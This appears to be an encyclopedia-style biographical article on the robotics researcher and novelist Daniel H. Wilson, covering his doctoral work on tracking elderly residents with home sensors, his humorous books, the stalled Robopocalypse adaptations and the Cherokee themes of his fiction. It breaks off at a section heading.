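# Daniel H. Wilson: from robotics research at Carnegie Mellon to bestselling fiction

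## Who is Daniel H. Wilson, and what did he research at Carnegie Mellon?

Daniel H. Wilson (born March 6, 1978) is an American author, best known for his science fiction about robots, and a citizen of the Cherokee Nation. He grew up in Tulsa, Oklahoma, earned a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2005, and then became a full-time writer. His first book, *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*, a comic survival manual he wrote as a student, came out the same year. In 2008 he hosted a History Channel series, *The Works*. His novel *Robopocalypse* (2011), about a war between people and the machines they depend on, became a New York Times bestseller. He has since written *The Andromeda Evolution* (2019), the authorized sequel to Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*, and *Hole in the Sky* (2025), which his author biography in Uncanny Magazine describes as "a tale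 of Native first contact with extraterrestrials". He lives in Portland, Oregon.

Wilson's thesis at Carnegie Mellon was about the homes of old people and how much a computer can work out from a few dozen switches and motion detectors installed there.

### From Tulsa to Pittsburgh

In Lightspeed's interview *Daniel H. Wilson*, Wilson said that he and his father swam at the Y every Saturday, then stopped at Three Bees, a used bookstore in Tulsa, where he traded in the previous week's science fiction books for others. Many of them featured robots. In high school he began sending short stories to science fiction magazines, but he sold none.

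Wilson studied computer science at the University of Tulsa, with a semester of philosophy in Melbourne, and graduated in 2000. At Tulsa he first became interested in genetic algorithms, programs that find solutions by varying a population of candidates and keeping the best. He then moved on to artificial intelligence and machine learning, and realized that people could study such things for a living. He chose Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, a department of the university's School of Computer Science, for its breadth. In a 2011 profile, Carnegie Mellon University's *Robopocalypse*, he listed speech recognition, human-computer interaction, statistics and gerontology among the fields he had worked in. Some students at the institute build robot legs and arms, but Wilson told Lightspeed that he worked on the mathematics and "the brains".

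He left with two master's degrees and a doctorate, dated 2003, 2004 and 2005. One master's was in robotics. His biographies from 2005 list the other as data mining, and later ones list it as machine learning.

He also spent time in industrial laboratories. The author note for his first book, on the bookseller Fishpond's site, mentions Microsoft Research, the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and Intel Research Seattle, and he had another internship at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. His patents reflect the PARC connection. Lightspeed credits him with four, and those listed in TREA's patent directory, under *Daniel H. Wilson*, also name Paul Aoki and concern audio for people in conversation. They were issued from 2013 to 2016, years after Wilson had stopped doing research. "The Mad Hatter's Cocktail Party", a 2003 conference paper on a similar subject, describes a shared audio system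 in which a group can hold several conversations at once. It is the earliest of six papers in the bibliography *Daniel H. Wilson*; Wilson himself counts more than a dozen, presumably including workshop papers. Intel mattered more than PARC to his thesis. Matthai Philipose, a researcher at Intel's Seattle laboratory, co-wrote three of the papers discussed below.

### Growing old at home

Wilson's doctoral thesis, *Assistive Intelligent Environments for Automatic In-Home Health Monitoring* (2005), starts from the problem that older people need more outside help with their health, and the American care system could not provide enough of it. One response is aging in place, which means living safely and independently at home instead of moving to a care facility. That works only if somebody notices when a person stops coping, and Wilson wanted to automate part of this monitoring in the home.

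To work out who was doing what in a home, Wilson used cheap burglar alarm parts: motion detectors, and contact switches that register when a door opens or closes. These are called anonymous binary sensors because each one reports only on or off and doesn't identify who triggered it. He chose them over cameras, which would answer most questions about who is doing what but which few people would want in the bathroom, and over worn tags, which work only as long as their owners remember to wear them.

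Before building anything, Wilson asked the people who already did the job. For *In-Home Assessment of the Activities of Daily Living of the Elderly*, Wilson, Consolvo and colleagues (2005) interviewed five case managers at an agency in Oklahoma, for about 90 minutes each. Together they looked after more than 150 clients. Case managers visit or telephone elderly people to check how well they manage the "activities of daily living", such as bathing, dressing, preparing food and eating. One compared the work to being a detective, and the interviews support the comparison. Clients hid their falls because they feared being sent to a nursing home. Case managers did most checks by telephone, where they could verify very little, and the paid aides who helped in the home worked without supervision and tended to exaggerate their hours.

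The case managers wanted a monitor to flag sudden changes in routine and help them decide whom to visit first. Most said that just knowing whether a client was at home would make scheduling much easier, so even coarse information from crude sensors has value. But most of the five doubted that their clients would accept such a system, and they warned against anything that looked like a "tattle-tale". Most also raised privacy concerns, and most feared for their own jobs. The supervisor among them saw a way to give each case manager more clients, which gives some support to that fear. Five women from one agency are too few to represent the profession, and the thesis includes a second phase of study after the interviews.

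### Tracking people who share a house

Wilson and Chris Atkeson, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, published the technical core of the thesis in 2005. They called the problem simultaneous tracking and activity recognition (STAR). It involved inferring each person's location and activity together, using each to help infer the other. Their activity recognition was rudimentary. Every second, the system estimated which room each person was in and whether they were moving or still.

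Each estimate improves the other. For example, a new reading from the kitchen is more likely to come from someone who was walking down the hall than from someone who has been still in the bedroom for an hour.

For a person living alone, a standard tool called a Bayes filter is enough. Let $x_t$ be the person's state at second $t$ (a room, plus moving or still) and $z_t$ the sensor readings in that second. The filter keeps a probability for every possible state and updates them all each second:

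$$p(x_t \mid z_{1:t}) \;\propto\; p(z_t \mid x_t) \sum_{x_{t-1}} p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})\, p(x_{t-1} \mid z_{1:t-1})$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term holds the probabilities from a second ago. The term before it is a motion model, which gives the chance of passing from one state to another. For example, someone in the kitchen could be in the hall a second later, but not in the attic. Summing over the earlier states gives a prediction. The first term is a sensor model, which gives the chance of these readings if the person is in that state. Multiplying by it corrects the prediction. With 20 rooms and two kinds of activity there are 40 states, so the calculation is trivial for a computer.

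This stops working when a second person lives in the home. If the kitchen and bedroom detectors fire in the same second and both readings go to one person's filter, that person seems to be in two places. The system must first decide which person caused which reading, a step known as data association, and the number of possible decisions grows very fast. If $m$ people cause one reading each, there are $m!$ ways to match readings to people in a single second, and $(m!)^t$ ways over $t$ seconds. For one person this is always 1, but for three people over ten seconds it is $6^{10}$, about 60 million, and for two people over half an hour it is $2^{1800}$, a number with 542 digits.

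Nobody can check them all, and Wilson and Atkeson did not try. They used a particle filter, a method that keeps many weighted guesses about a hidden situation and updates them as data arrive. Theirs was of a type called Rao-Blackwellised, after two statisticians, in which the computer guesses only what it cannot calculate. Write $\theta_{1:t}$ for the assignments of readings to people so far and $X_t$ for the states of all the residents together. Then

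$$p(X_t, \theta_{1:t} \mid z_{1:t}) = p(X_t \mid \theta_{1:t}, z_{1:t})\; p(\theta_{1:t} \mid z_{1:t})$$

The filter samples the second factor, over assignments, because the number of possible assignments grows too quickly to enumerate. It can compute the first factor exactly. Once the assignments are fixed, each resident has a separate stream of readings, and the one-person Bayes filter gives that resident's exact probabilities. For three people, this takes three separate lists of 40 states instead of $40^3$, or 64,000, joint combinations.

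Each particle holds one hypothesis about which resident caused each reading, and a list of probabilities for every resident. When new readings arrive, the filter uses the motion model to move each resident's probabilities forward for each particle, and randomly assigns the readings to residents, favouring plausible assignments. It then updates each resident's probabilities exactly. The filter gives more weight to particles whose predictions fitted the readings, copies them, and discards those that fitted poorly.

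Suppose two residents, Ann and Ben, are both in the living room when the hall and kitchen detectors fire together. In some particles Ann goes to the kitchen and Ben to the hall, and in others they are swapped. At that moment, the data fit both possibilities equally well. If the person in the hall then goes into Ann's bedroom and stays there, the particles that place Ann in the hall gain weight, because a motion model fitted to her habits makes her the more likely visitor. If neither resident does anything so characteristic, the filter may settle on the wrong possibility and keep confusing the two for a long time.

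### What happened in the real house

After trials in simulation, Wilson and Atkeson tested the method in a house with 20 rooms, 24 motion detectors and 24 contact switches. Wilson was one of the residents. (His first book's author note has him in a "fully wired smart house in Pittsburgh" with "several unsuspecting roommates".)

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two people, scripted, 30 minutes | over 98% |
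| Three residents, five days of ordinary life | 84.6% |
| The same five days, only when all three were at home | 86.4% |
| The same, with sleeping hours removed | 73.7% |

The third figure is slightly higher than the second, even though three people at home should be harder to track than one or two. The reason is probably sleep. Everyone is home at night, and sleepers stay in one room and set off almost no sensors, so a tracker that has placed each person in the right bed stays correct for hours. The last two figures together imply that sleep made up at least 48% of the time when all three were at home.

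The method is therefore best judged by the 73.7% figure, because data association is only difficult when several people are up and about. The activities a case manager wants to know about (cooking, washing, eating) happen in those same hours, when the tracker was wrong about a quarter of the time. Restricting the system to people who live alone wouldn't avoid the problem, since a visiting aide makes two people in the house. Still, 73.7% is a real achievement for 48 very simple devices tracking three unlabelled people over five days of unscripted life. But the test covered only one house, and the experimenter lived in it.

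### Naming activities and rating them

A caregiver cannot learn from room-level tracking whether someone has had breakfast. That requires activity recognition, which means inferring from sensor data what a person is doing. Programs usually learn to do this from examples that people have labelled, but the labels are a nuisance to collect. Keeping a diary is a burden, people forget, and hiring an observer costs too much.

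*Using Context History for Data Collection in the Home* (Wilson, Wyatt and Philipose, 2005) described a game-like quiz that turned stored sensor readings into a scrolling row of icons for events such as "refrigerator open", "refrigerator closed" and "cold water on". The player picked the matching activity from a list. Ten volunteers aged 25 to 32 made snacks, washed up and brushed their teeth in Wilson's own kitchen and bathroom, then took the quiz about five days later. Each saw 24 episodes, a third of which were fakes that matched no activity, and on average they identified 82% correctly.

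The more useful result was that, leaving out the fakes, the volunteers scored 89% on both their own activities and a stranger's. If that holds up, a relative or a paid helper could do the labelling at any time, instead of the old person. Players had trouble telling hand-washing from face-washing by the icons, though. The researchers had also divided the sensor stream into episodes by hand. In a separate small test, a program that had learned from instructional web pages which objects go with which activities divided the stream with a little over 70% accuracy.

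The last part of the thesis deals with how well someone carries out a routine. In *Maximum A Posteriori Path Estimation with Input Trace Perturbation*, Wilson and Philipose wanted a program that could grade an activity and justify a failing grade. They modelled a routine such as making tea as a series of hidden steps, each tending to produce certain observable actions (using the kettle, opening a cupboard). The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method, finds the most likely series of steps behind a given record of actions. Their extension, the k-Edits Viterbi algorithm, can first add or delete up to $k$ actions in the record. If the original record's likelihood is below a pass mark, the program raises $k$ until an edited version passes. The edits explain the failing grade by showing, for example, which action the person left out or repeated.

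When the algorithm adds an action to a step, it need only consider the most likely action for that step, since any other would lower the score. This avoids searching every possible edit, which would be impractical. The computation then grows as $TN^2K^3$, for $T$ recorded actions, $N$ steps and at most $K$ edits, which is manageable.

Wilson and Philipose tested the program on records into which they had deliberately introduced errors. A basic model did not detect hurried tea-making, but a model that included the normal duration of each step did. The second model missed a stove that someone had turned on and never turned off, so they had to add an explicit rule that turning it on must eventually be followed by turning it off. The program then supplied the missing step. Its advice could be strange. When a record showed that someone had begun making tea, stopped and started again, the program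 kept the best parts of both attempts, whereas a human adviser would have told the person to drop one of them. Because the errors were artificial, the experiments do not show how often the program would raise a false alarm over a healthy person who sometimes makes tea differently.

### Tracking several residents since 2005

A grade of this kind requires a record that belongs to one person, so in a shared home it depends on data association, the still unsolved problem of matching each sensor event to a resident. In *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning*, Chen, Cumin and colleagues (2026) track every resident at once, including those not setting off any sensors, and credit Wilson and Atkeson with first defining this approach. They replace the particle filter because, as residents and readings multiply, it needs an impractical number of particles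 to cover the plausible assignments. They instead train neural networks, including a small language model, to assign each event using the recent history of all the residents.

Their best accuracy on three public datasets ranges from about 0.76 to 0.82. These figures can't be compared with Wilson's percentages, because they measure consistency within runs of 16 events, and crediting every event to a single resident already scores between 0.55 and 0.73. Mistakes also accumulate, as they would for Ann and Ben. On the least scripted dataset, the accuracy of one version falls from 0.908 over the shortest runs to 0.457 over runs of 128 events. Chen and colleagues also cite a survey of 46 studies of health monitoring in smart homes, which found no clinical study that had properly validated such sensors in a realistic shared home.

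## How did he move from research to bestselling books, film and television?

Wilson left those problems to other researchers. In the last year of his doctorate he started writing a comic manual on what to do when robots attack, and Bloomsbury published it in November 2005 as *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*. According to Carnegie Mellon University, he defended his thesis one day and set off on a book tour the next.

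### A joke with engineering in it

Wilson told Gerson, who wrote about the book for Carnegie Mellon, that he got the idea from talking with friends about the evil robots of television and film. He thought real robots deserved better, according to Willamette Week's *Mr. Roboto*. So he wrote a parody of a survival handbook, with chapters such as "How to Stop a Modular Robot" and "How to Fool Speech Recognition". The situations were absurd, but Wilson said roboticists had vetted the book, according to Animation World Network's *27-Year-Old Robotics Ph.D. Options Robot Book*. He later described it to Lightspeed as a "painless delivery method for knowledge about robots and robotics".

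Much of the advice relies on the fact that a robot can act only on what its sensors pick up, so breaking or fooling them disables a good part of the machine. When The World (2014) asked Wilson for his top tip nine years later, he still said to go for the sensors first, because they are delicate and disabling them gives the human time to run away.

For hand-to-hand combat with a humanoid robot, Wilson's advice is to smear yourself with mud and go for the cameras, according to a New York Times passage quoted by Technology Liberation Front (2006). Infrared cameras detect the heat that objects give off. Skin is usually warmer than its surroundings, so a person shows up as a bright shape. Wet mud is cooler and blurs that shape until the mud warms up. Another tip, from a reader's list reproduced in Schneier on Security's *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*, is to put rocks in your shoes to change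 your walk, because gait recognition programs identify people by how they walk.

Decoys exploit a robot's difficulty in interpreting what it sees. Wilson told Lightspeed that a robot might see a round object flying towards it and be unable to tell a balloon from a bowling ball, because it has no context such as a birthday party or a bowling alley. To be safe, it must treat every such object as a bowling ball, so a few harmless ones can keep it busy. That was a fair description of robots in 2011, but it fits current ones much less well.

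He also made fun of his own field. He warned residents of a "smart" house to be suspicious if it suggests testing the microwave by putting their head inside.

### Leaving research

Wilson's agent told Publishers Weekly (2010) that the book had sold about 65,000 copies. Wilson promoted it at places including Google and Microsoft. He considered a 2006 award from Wired magazine the turning point.

In Scientific American's *Daniel H. Wilson on Finding a Native Take on Traditional Alien Invasion*, Wilson said that he had wanted to write science fiction since childhood, and that he studied science "as a consolation prize" when his stories went nowhere. Then he found that people were suddenly interested in his fiction because he had the degree, and he took "a hard left turn" back to it. Publishers Weekly wrote that he fell into writing "almost by accident", and a joke book was an unlikely way to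 realize his ambition, but the stories he sent to magazines in high school support his account.

His version compresses the timeline, though. For several years the degree mostly helped him sell humorous nonfiction. *Where's My Jetpack?*, about the future that science fiction had promised, and *How to Build a Robot Army* both came out in 2007. *The Mad Scientist Hall of Fame* followed in 2008, and *Bro-Jitsu*, a children's guide to fighting with siblings, in 2010. Publishers Weekly called the success of these follow-ups "lukewarm". He was also a contributing editor at *Popular Mechanics*, and his History Channel series, *The Works*, explained the science behind everyday things. His first novels did not appear until 2011. That year he told Carnegie Mellon University that he loved writing every day but sometimes missed the "objective feeling of accomplishment" of science and engineering.

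Hollywood showed more interest in Wilson's early books than book buyers did. Paramount optioned *How to Survive a Robot Uprising* before it went on sale. A film option is a paid, time-limited right to buy the film rights to a work, and most options never lead to a film. The comedy writers Thomas Lennon and Ben Garant worked on the project, and in 2006 the comedian Mike Myers signed on to star, but the film was never made. Paramount also optioned *How to Build a Robot Army*. Nickelodeon optioned *Bro-Jitsu* and hired Wilson to write the script, then let the option lapse. Claire Lundberg, who tracked books for Tribeca Films, told Publishers Weekly that the first of these sales was an early case of studios buying a "high concept" comic idea before readers had tested it.

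### *Robopocalypse*

*Robopocalypse*, which Doubleday published in June 2011, is much darker. Near the end of a war against machines, a resistance fighter named Cormac Wallace finds a black cube about the size of a basketball. It holds the machines' recordings of the war, including the deeds of the people who fought them. The novel is his account of those recordings, in order, so readers know from the first chapter that the humans win. It moves between a congresswoman's daughter, a repairman in Tokyo, a young hacker in London, soldiers and others.

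The enemy is Archos, an artificial intelligence that a professor creates in a sealed laboratory to see how far it can develop. Archos tells him that he has made humanity obsolete, then kills him by removing the oxygen from the room. It then measures how people respond to a few odd incidents, in which a domestic robot attacks workers in a frozen yogurt shop and a talking doll turns on a child. Months later, at a moment the survivors call Zero Hour, cars hunt pedestrians, planes crash into streets and lifts drop their passengers.

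Wilson chose ordinary machines deliberately. He told Lightspeed that there aren't enough missiles to kill everybody, so the threat had to come from technology people use every day. Some of his characters get a telephone call from a relative asking to meet, but the voice is synthetic and the meeting place is a trap. He also tried to treat the humanoid robots as real products. No company could sell a household robot that might hurt its owner by accident, so his are built for safety and carry licence plates, and people shove them and spray paint on them. His military humanoid is unarmed. Wilson reasoned that a gun on wheels kills more efficiently, so an army would want a human shape only for a sentry that greets people, learns local customs and remembers faces.

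Large, strange machines appear only later in the book because Archos needs time to develop them. The machines keep evolving, so a character who meets the same kind of robot twice will probably find the second one changed. Wilson was strict about this. He is annoyed that the robots in the *Terminator* films, which could crush a person on the spot, throw their victims across the room so they can stalk them again. He thinks this habit comes from horror films and isn't something a robot would do.

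Archos's motives are harder to make out. Wilson told Lightspeed that fictional AIs are often consumed with either destroying humanity or emulating it. He didn't object to that, but he wanted to work out the story from the robot's perspective. Archos instead realizes that life is rare and that living things hold an enormous amount of information in their DNA and behaviour, so it wants to preserve and study life. It also wants people and sentient robots to live as equals, and it starts the war to win machines a place. Wilson argued that people don't simply grant each other rights, and that those without them usually have to fight or prove themselves indispensable.

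Wilson admitted that the book never states this plan outright. *Wilson, Daniel H*, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, instead describes Archos as a rogue AI that orders the world's robots to annihilate "creatures of flesh". The plot supports Wilson's account more than that summary suggests. A group of sentient humanoid robots breaks free of Archos and fights alongside the humans, and one of them, Nine Oh Two, destroys it. But Archos has killed so many people by then that a reader could easily miss the idea of equality.

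### Selling a hundred pages

Wilson had written only about a hundred pages when he sold the book. His agent sent them to publishers, and somebody passed them on to film studios, as he told Hogg (2011) in *Rising to the Big Screen*. DreamWorks, Steven Spielberg's company, called and wanted to close a deal that day. Wilson's representatives guessed from the speed that Spielberg himself was involved, and Wilson flew out to meet him the following week. Spielberg said the film could be "Saving Private Ryan with robots".

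DreamWorks and Doubleday announced both purchases together in a press release, *DreamWorks Studios and Doubleday Acquire Rights to 'Robopocalypse'* (2009), posted on November 16, 2009. TheWrap's *Steven Spielberg to Direct ‘Robopocalypse’ After ‘War Horse’* also dates the rights deal to November 2009. Publishers Weekly mistakenly dated the news to October 2010, when DreamWorks announced that Spielberg would direct, and wrote that no publisher had yet bought the novel. In the press release, Wilson's editor at Doubleday called it one of the most exciting novels he had read in a very long time, although it was then a hundred pages and an outline.

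Work on the film then began to shape the book. The screenwriter, Drew Goddard, had started his script from only those pages and an annotated table of contents that kept changing. He pressed Wilson for more, warning that Spielberg was making things up in the meantime and that the sooner the chapters came, the more of the film would be Wilson's. He also questioned the story's logic and practical details, since he had to solve the same problems himself. The production designer, Guy Dyas, had to draw everything, so he wanted to know exactly what the "Big Happy", a household robot, looked like and why it worked as it did. Wilson told Lightspeed that he often had only a bare idea of a scene until Dyas asked about it, and then wrote the new imagery into the novel. He had no official role in the film, though, and told Hogg that he probably should have asked for one in the contract.

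Doubleday planned a six-figure marketing campaign, and the novel reached number 13 on the New York Times list, where it stayed for one week, according to EarlyWord's *ROBOPOCALYPSE Next for Spielberg*. Stephen King praised it as "terrific page-turning fun". The most common complaint was about its characters. Glen Weldon's NPR review, *Bad 'Bots, Bad 'Bots, Whatcha Gonna Do?*, found that the short fragments left them as "broad types" for about half the book, until Wilson had returned to them often enough for readers to care. But Weldon also thought the book unusually hopeful for its genre, and liked that it opens with the defeat of Archos.

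The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is harsher, and says the war was designed less for readers than for the cinema. The way Wilson wrote the book partly supports this. But a studio wouldn't have seen the fragments and recovered records as easy to film, and Wilson himself thought the book had too much in it for one movie.

### Seventeen years without a film

Spielberg planned to start shooting the film in January 2012 for release in 2013. He made *Lincoln* first, and the release date slipped to April 2014. Chris Hemsworth, Anne Hathaway and Ben Whishaw were to star. In November 2012, Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2012) reported that the Hollywood Reporter had ranked Wilson 15th among the most powerful authors in Hollywood, on a list that included J.K. Rowling and Stephen King. Six weeks later, Spielberg put the film on hold.

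Spielberg's spokesman said in January 2013 that the script wasn't ready and the film would cost too much. Spielberg insisted he had not given up. According to JoBlo's *Steven Spielberg has delayed his return to sci-fi with Robopocalypse indefinitely*, he had found a more personal way into the story and told the crew to look for other jobs while he started a new script, which he estimated would delay the film by six to eight months. In March 2018 Variety reported that Michael Bay, the director of the *Transformers* films, had lined it up as one of his next two projects, but he never made it either. Dark Horizons' *Michael Bay Sets His Next Two Films* attributed the handover to Spielberg's schedule.

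In 2026 Spielberg told Empire magazine that money had been the obstacle. The film would have cost more than any he had directed, and he called it a "company-ender", as JoBlo's *Steven Spielberg on why Robopocalypse didn’t happen* reported. His explanation is believable, because DreamWorks would have had to finance a budget of around $200 million soon after doing badly with another expensive science fiction film, *Cowboys & Aliens*, as /Film's *Why Steven Spielberg's Robopocalypse Movie Was Canceled* pointed out.

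Wilson told Cosmic Log (2025) that he still hoped for a film but was "not holding my breath". On November 2, 2026, news broke that *Robopocalypse* was being developed as a television series instead. Ron Howard would direct the first episode, and Akiva Goldsman, who wrote *A Beautiful Mind* for him, would write it and run the show. Spielberg's Amblin is an executive producer. According to Franklin (2026), in *Ron Howard Plans "Robopocalypse" TV Series*, no network or streaming service had joined at that point, so the series is still in development and may stall, as the film did.

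Howard called Wilson's future "increasingly plausible" in a statement quoted in *NYT bestseller ‘Robopocalypse’ is getting a TV series* (Spry, 2026). Some months earlier, /Film had argued that the novel reflects less the threat from today's AI than an older fear that machines will rise up to kill or enslave people. Both have a point, since the robot armies resemble those in *The Terminator*, but criminals now use AI to imitate relatives' voices on the telephone.

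### Later novels and stories

In *Amped* (2012), implants that enhance their users' abilities have become common enough to frighten everyone else, and the users face persecution. Wilson expected something like this to happen. He told The World that medical treatments get easier and cheaper and then spread, as drugs for attention disorders have spread to students who want to study harder. It would be hard to forbid a treatment for a disability because it made the patient too clever. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that persecution of this kind is familiar from superhero novels. Summit Entertainment optioned the book while Wilson was still writing it, then let the option lapse. Wharton reports in *Robopocalypse Author's New Novel Has Already Scored A Movie Deal* that Working Title Films took it up with Alex Proyas, who made *I, Robot*, as director, but that film hasn't been made either.

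*Robogenesis* (2014), the sequel to *Robopocalypse*, combines the two ideas. The war has left some survivors with machine parts, and unmodified people turn on them. A new AI threatens the world, and Archos may have survived and may now side with humans.

*The Clockwork Dynasty* (2017) is about humanlike machines that have lived secretly among people for centuries. *Portland Writer Daniel H. Wilson's Sci-Fi Vision Nets Major Movie Deal* (McCann, 2015) reports that Fox bought an unfinished book of his, titled *Avtomat*, in December 2015. It was probably this novel, which calls its machines *avtomat*. *The Andromeda Evolution* (2019) is Wilson's authorized sequel to Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain* (1969), in which scientists race to understand a deadly microbe from space. The sequel sends a new team into the Amazon, where the microbe has reappeared in another form. Daniel H. Wilson's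 website lists *The Clockwork Dynasty* and *The Andromeda Evolution* as New York Times bestsellers.

His short stories often take a stock device of science fiction and reverse its purpose. In "Helmet", powered armour, which usually turns its wearer into a super-soldier, moves the limbs of a prisoner who can control only his face. A government uses such prisoners to commit murders, then executes them for the crimes. In "The Executor", a rich man leaves his fortune to an AI modelled on his own personality, and his descendants fight over it for centuries. Wilson collected his stories in *Guardian Angels & Other Monsters* (2018) and edited the anthologies *Robot Uprisings* (2014) and *Press Start to Play* (2015) with John Joseph Adams. He has also written comics, including the DC series *Earth 2: Society*.

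One of the stories did reach the screen, as Giacomo Cimini's short film *The Nostalgist* (2014). Wilson published the story on Tor.com in 2009. It is about an old man and a boy who wear devices over their eyes and ears to make a grim city look and sound pleasant. None of the studio deals for Wilson's books has yet led to a feature film or a series.

### *Hole in the Sky* and current projects

The most likely exception is *Hole in the Sky*, his 2025 novel of first contact. Wilson told OPB (2025) that he sold the film to Netflix when he sold the novel. This time he is writing the script himself. Sterlin Harjo, a friend from Oklahoma who made the television series *Reservation Dogs*, is to direct, and Jason Bateman's company Aggregate Films is to produce, according to Stage & Studio's *Daniel H. Wilson, author*. Wilson and Harjo have walked over the Spiro Mounds, the ancient earthworks in Oklahoma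 where much of the story takes place, and found them lower than might suit a film. In November 2026, Spry described the project as "still alive at Netflix", which does not mean that filming has been scheduled.

Wilson also told Scientific American that he was developing a television show with Amblin and doing television work for AGBO, the production company of Joe and Anthony Russo, who directed several Marvel films. He did not name the Amblin show, which may be *Robopocalypse*.

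## How does his Cherokee citizenship enter his work?

Wilson has set two novels at ancient earthworks in eastern Oklahoma. He knew the real earthworks there, the Spiro Mounds, as a child, when he spent a good part of every summer on his grandparents' farm a couple of miles away. In Science Friday's *Sci-fi thriller combines aliens, robots, and Cherokee culture* (2026), he called the farm "our original Indian allotment after forced removal".

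### Removal, allotment and citizenship

The Cherokee Nation is a self-governing nation within the United States. It has its own police, courts and citizenship rules, and about 450,000 citizens, according to Coast to Coast AM's summary of its radio interview with Wilson, *Cherokee Nation & Robotics / Transhumanism & AI*. Its people once lived in the southern Appalachians, but in the 1830s the US government forced most of them to march to what is now eastern Oklahoma. Thousands died on the journey, known as the Trail of Tears.

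The Cherokee Nation held its land in Oklahoma in common until Congress ended this system around 1900. The federal Dawes Commission listed the Nation's citizens, and the government then divided the land into allotments, plots that each citizen owned separately. Much of the land soon passed to outsiders through sale or fraud, but Wilson's grandparents still had their allotted land.

Under the Nation's constitution, citizens must still descend from someone on the same Dawes lists. They need no minimum share of Cherokee ancestry, and the descendants of people whom Cherokees once enslaved also qualify. Citizenship is therefore a legal status, and a family story about a Cherokee ancestor does not confer it. This distinction is relevant to American Indians in Children's Literature's *ROBOPOCALYPSE by Daniel H. Wilson* (2011), a post by a blogger who often writes about claims to Native identity and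 was delighted to find that Wilson was "tribally enrolled".

### A robot world under a mound

The first of the two novels was the children's book *A Boy and His Bot* (2011). Code Lightfall, a shy sixth-grader, goes on a school trip to Mek Mound, where his Cherokee grandfather, an anthropologist, vanished a year earlier. He follows a metal insect into a hollow oak and falls into Mekhos, a land of robots. An ancient Native civilization built Mekhos as an experiment, and it has kept itself running ever since. Code's grandfather is there, under the control of a villain named Immortalis, according to the Publishers Weekly review.

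Wilson told Belfiore (2011), in *A Boy and His Bot*, that when settlers first came across such mounds, they made up stories to explain them because no one believed that Native Americans could have built anything so large. He wanted to use that air of mystery. A story about advanced machines under a mound could easily feed the same myth, but Wilson guards against this in the opening chapter, which Barnes & Noble's *A Boy and His Bot* reprints. Code's teacher tells the class that the mound builders were the ancestors of modern Native Americans, and Code thinks of them as his own ancestors.

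### Gray Horse

In *Robopocalypse*, published five months later, the Osage Nation holds out at Gray Horse, Oklahoma, and raises an army there while the machines destroy the federal government. Wilson explained the choice in an interview quoted by American Indians in Children's Literature. Oklahoma has dozens of tribal governments with their own police, hospitals, jails and laws, he said, and he had always felt that they would hold firm even if the wider world crumbled. The World (2016) reports that he gave the same reason on public radio.

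The idea is plausible up to a point. These governments survived the allotment years, when Congress tried to dissolve them and took away most of their powers for decades. But their hospitals and police now rely partly on federal money, which would stop in the collapse Wilson imagines.

In the sequel, *Robogenesis*, Gray Horse is no longer a refuge. An AI takes over one of its commanders through a device in his brain, and he turns the army on survivors who have machine parts. An academic review, also titled *Robogenesis*, begins with the complaint that critics of Native literature write mostly about the same seven authors. It adds that there are even fewer Native authors to choose from in science fiction, fantasy and horror.

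### *Hole in the Sky*

Wilson returned to the mounds in *Hole in the Sky*, which Doubleday published in October 2025. It opens in an underground bunker with a man known to colleagues only as the Man Downstairs. As a graduate student, he built a chatbot that turned earthquake data, radio noise from the stars and readings from his fitness tracker into silly poems. One poem gave the size and location of a solar eruption ten hours before it happened. The government seized the program, rebuilt it on quantum computers and locked him away to interpret it. In the excerpt *In a never-ending stream of data, a nonhuman voice emerges*, the machine picks up a voice he has never heard, and he warns the president that first contact is imminent.

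First contact means the first meeting between humans and a non-human intelligence. It also means the first meetings between Indigenous peoples and colonizers, which is why Wilson told Scientific American that the term is loaded for Native people. In the novel, something enormous passes the two Voyager spacecraft at the edge of the solar system and heads for the Spiro Mounds. Three more narrators converge on the site. Wilson based them on the three kinds of people he has known best (soldiers, scientists and Cherokees), and each responds to the unknown differently.

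Gavin Clark wants to destroy it. In OPB's *Portland author Daniel H. Wilson’s new thriller combines Indigenous knowledge with science fiction* (Marshall, 2025), Wilson described him as a CIA analyst, though the excerpt places him in a Defense Department group for emerging weapons. The character draws on Wilson's contract work for the Air Force. Gavin would be the hero in most films, and Wilson deliberately made his voice a little boring. During the book, Gavin learns that he doesn't have all the answers.

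Mikayla Johnson, a NASA astrophysicist, wants to understand the alien entity. She is young and Black, and feels judged both inside and outside NASA. She wears augmented reality glasses to help her read people's faces. When the entity starts speaking to her through them, she mistakes it for an AI. She becomes so intent on understanding it that she drifts away from humanity altogether. Skiffy and Fanty's *Book Review* describes her as excited by the changes she is undergoing while people around her are dying.

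Jim Hardgray, the Cherokee narrator, has lived beside something mysterious all his life, so he doesn't assume that the visitor has come to kill him or that he must take it apart at once. Wilson also told Coast to Coast AM that the characters in older Cherokee stories are neither purely good nor purely evil, and someone raised on such stories might well be slower to label a stranger an enemy. Jim is an electrician, a year sober, who lives near the mounds in a trailer that Wilson copied from his own grandfather's. He withdrew from his daughter, Tawny, after his son drowned, and she is 13 when they meet again. He has also drifted from Cherokee traditions and has to return to them to survive.

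But Wilson told Scientific American that there "really is no such thing as a Native point of view", and that he didn't want the Native character to win. He said all three characters are parts of his own personality and need each other to survive. Although Jim is calm, he comes to believe, according to Skiffy and Fanty, that this isn't first contact, because the thing has been here before, and that it is still very bad news.

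Reviewers mostly praised the book. Publishers Weekly gave it a starred review and called it "a masterful feat", as quoted in BookBrowse's *Hole in the Sky*. Scientific American named it one of the ten best fiction books of 2025, and the American Library Association (2026) gave it one of that year's ten Alex Awards, for adult books that appeal to teenagers. The main complaint was that it is confusing. Kirkus Reviews' *Hole in the Sky* found it "deeper, weirder, and harder to shake off" than a robot uprising but "occasionally unclear". Reading Reality's reviewer gave it a B in *#BookReview*, wrote that its many elements "didn't quite gel into a whole", and wanted more of the Native stories at its heart. These reviews are a weak guide to how well Wilson handled the Cherokee material. Skiffy and Fanty found the characters authentic but admitted having no authority to judge. Tommy Orange, a Cheyenne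 and Arapaho novelist, admired how the book incorporates "Indigenous lives and knowledge", but in a quotation for the publisher.

### Who built the Spiro Mounds?

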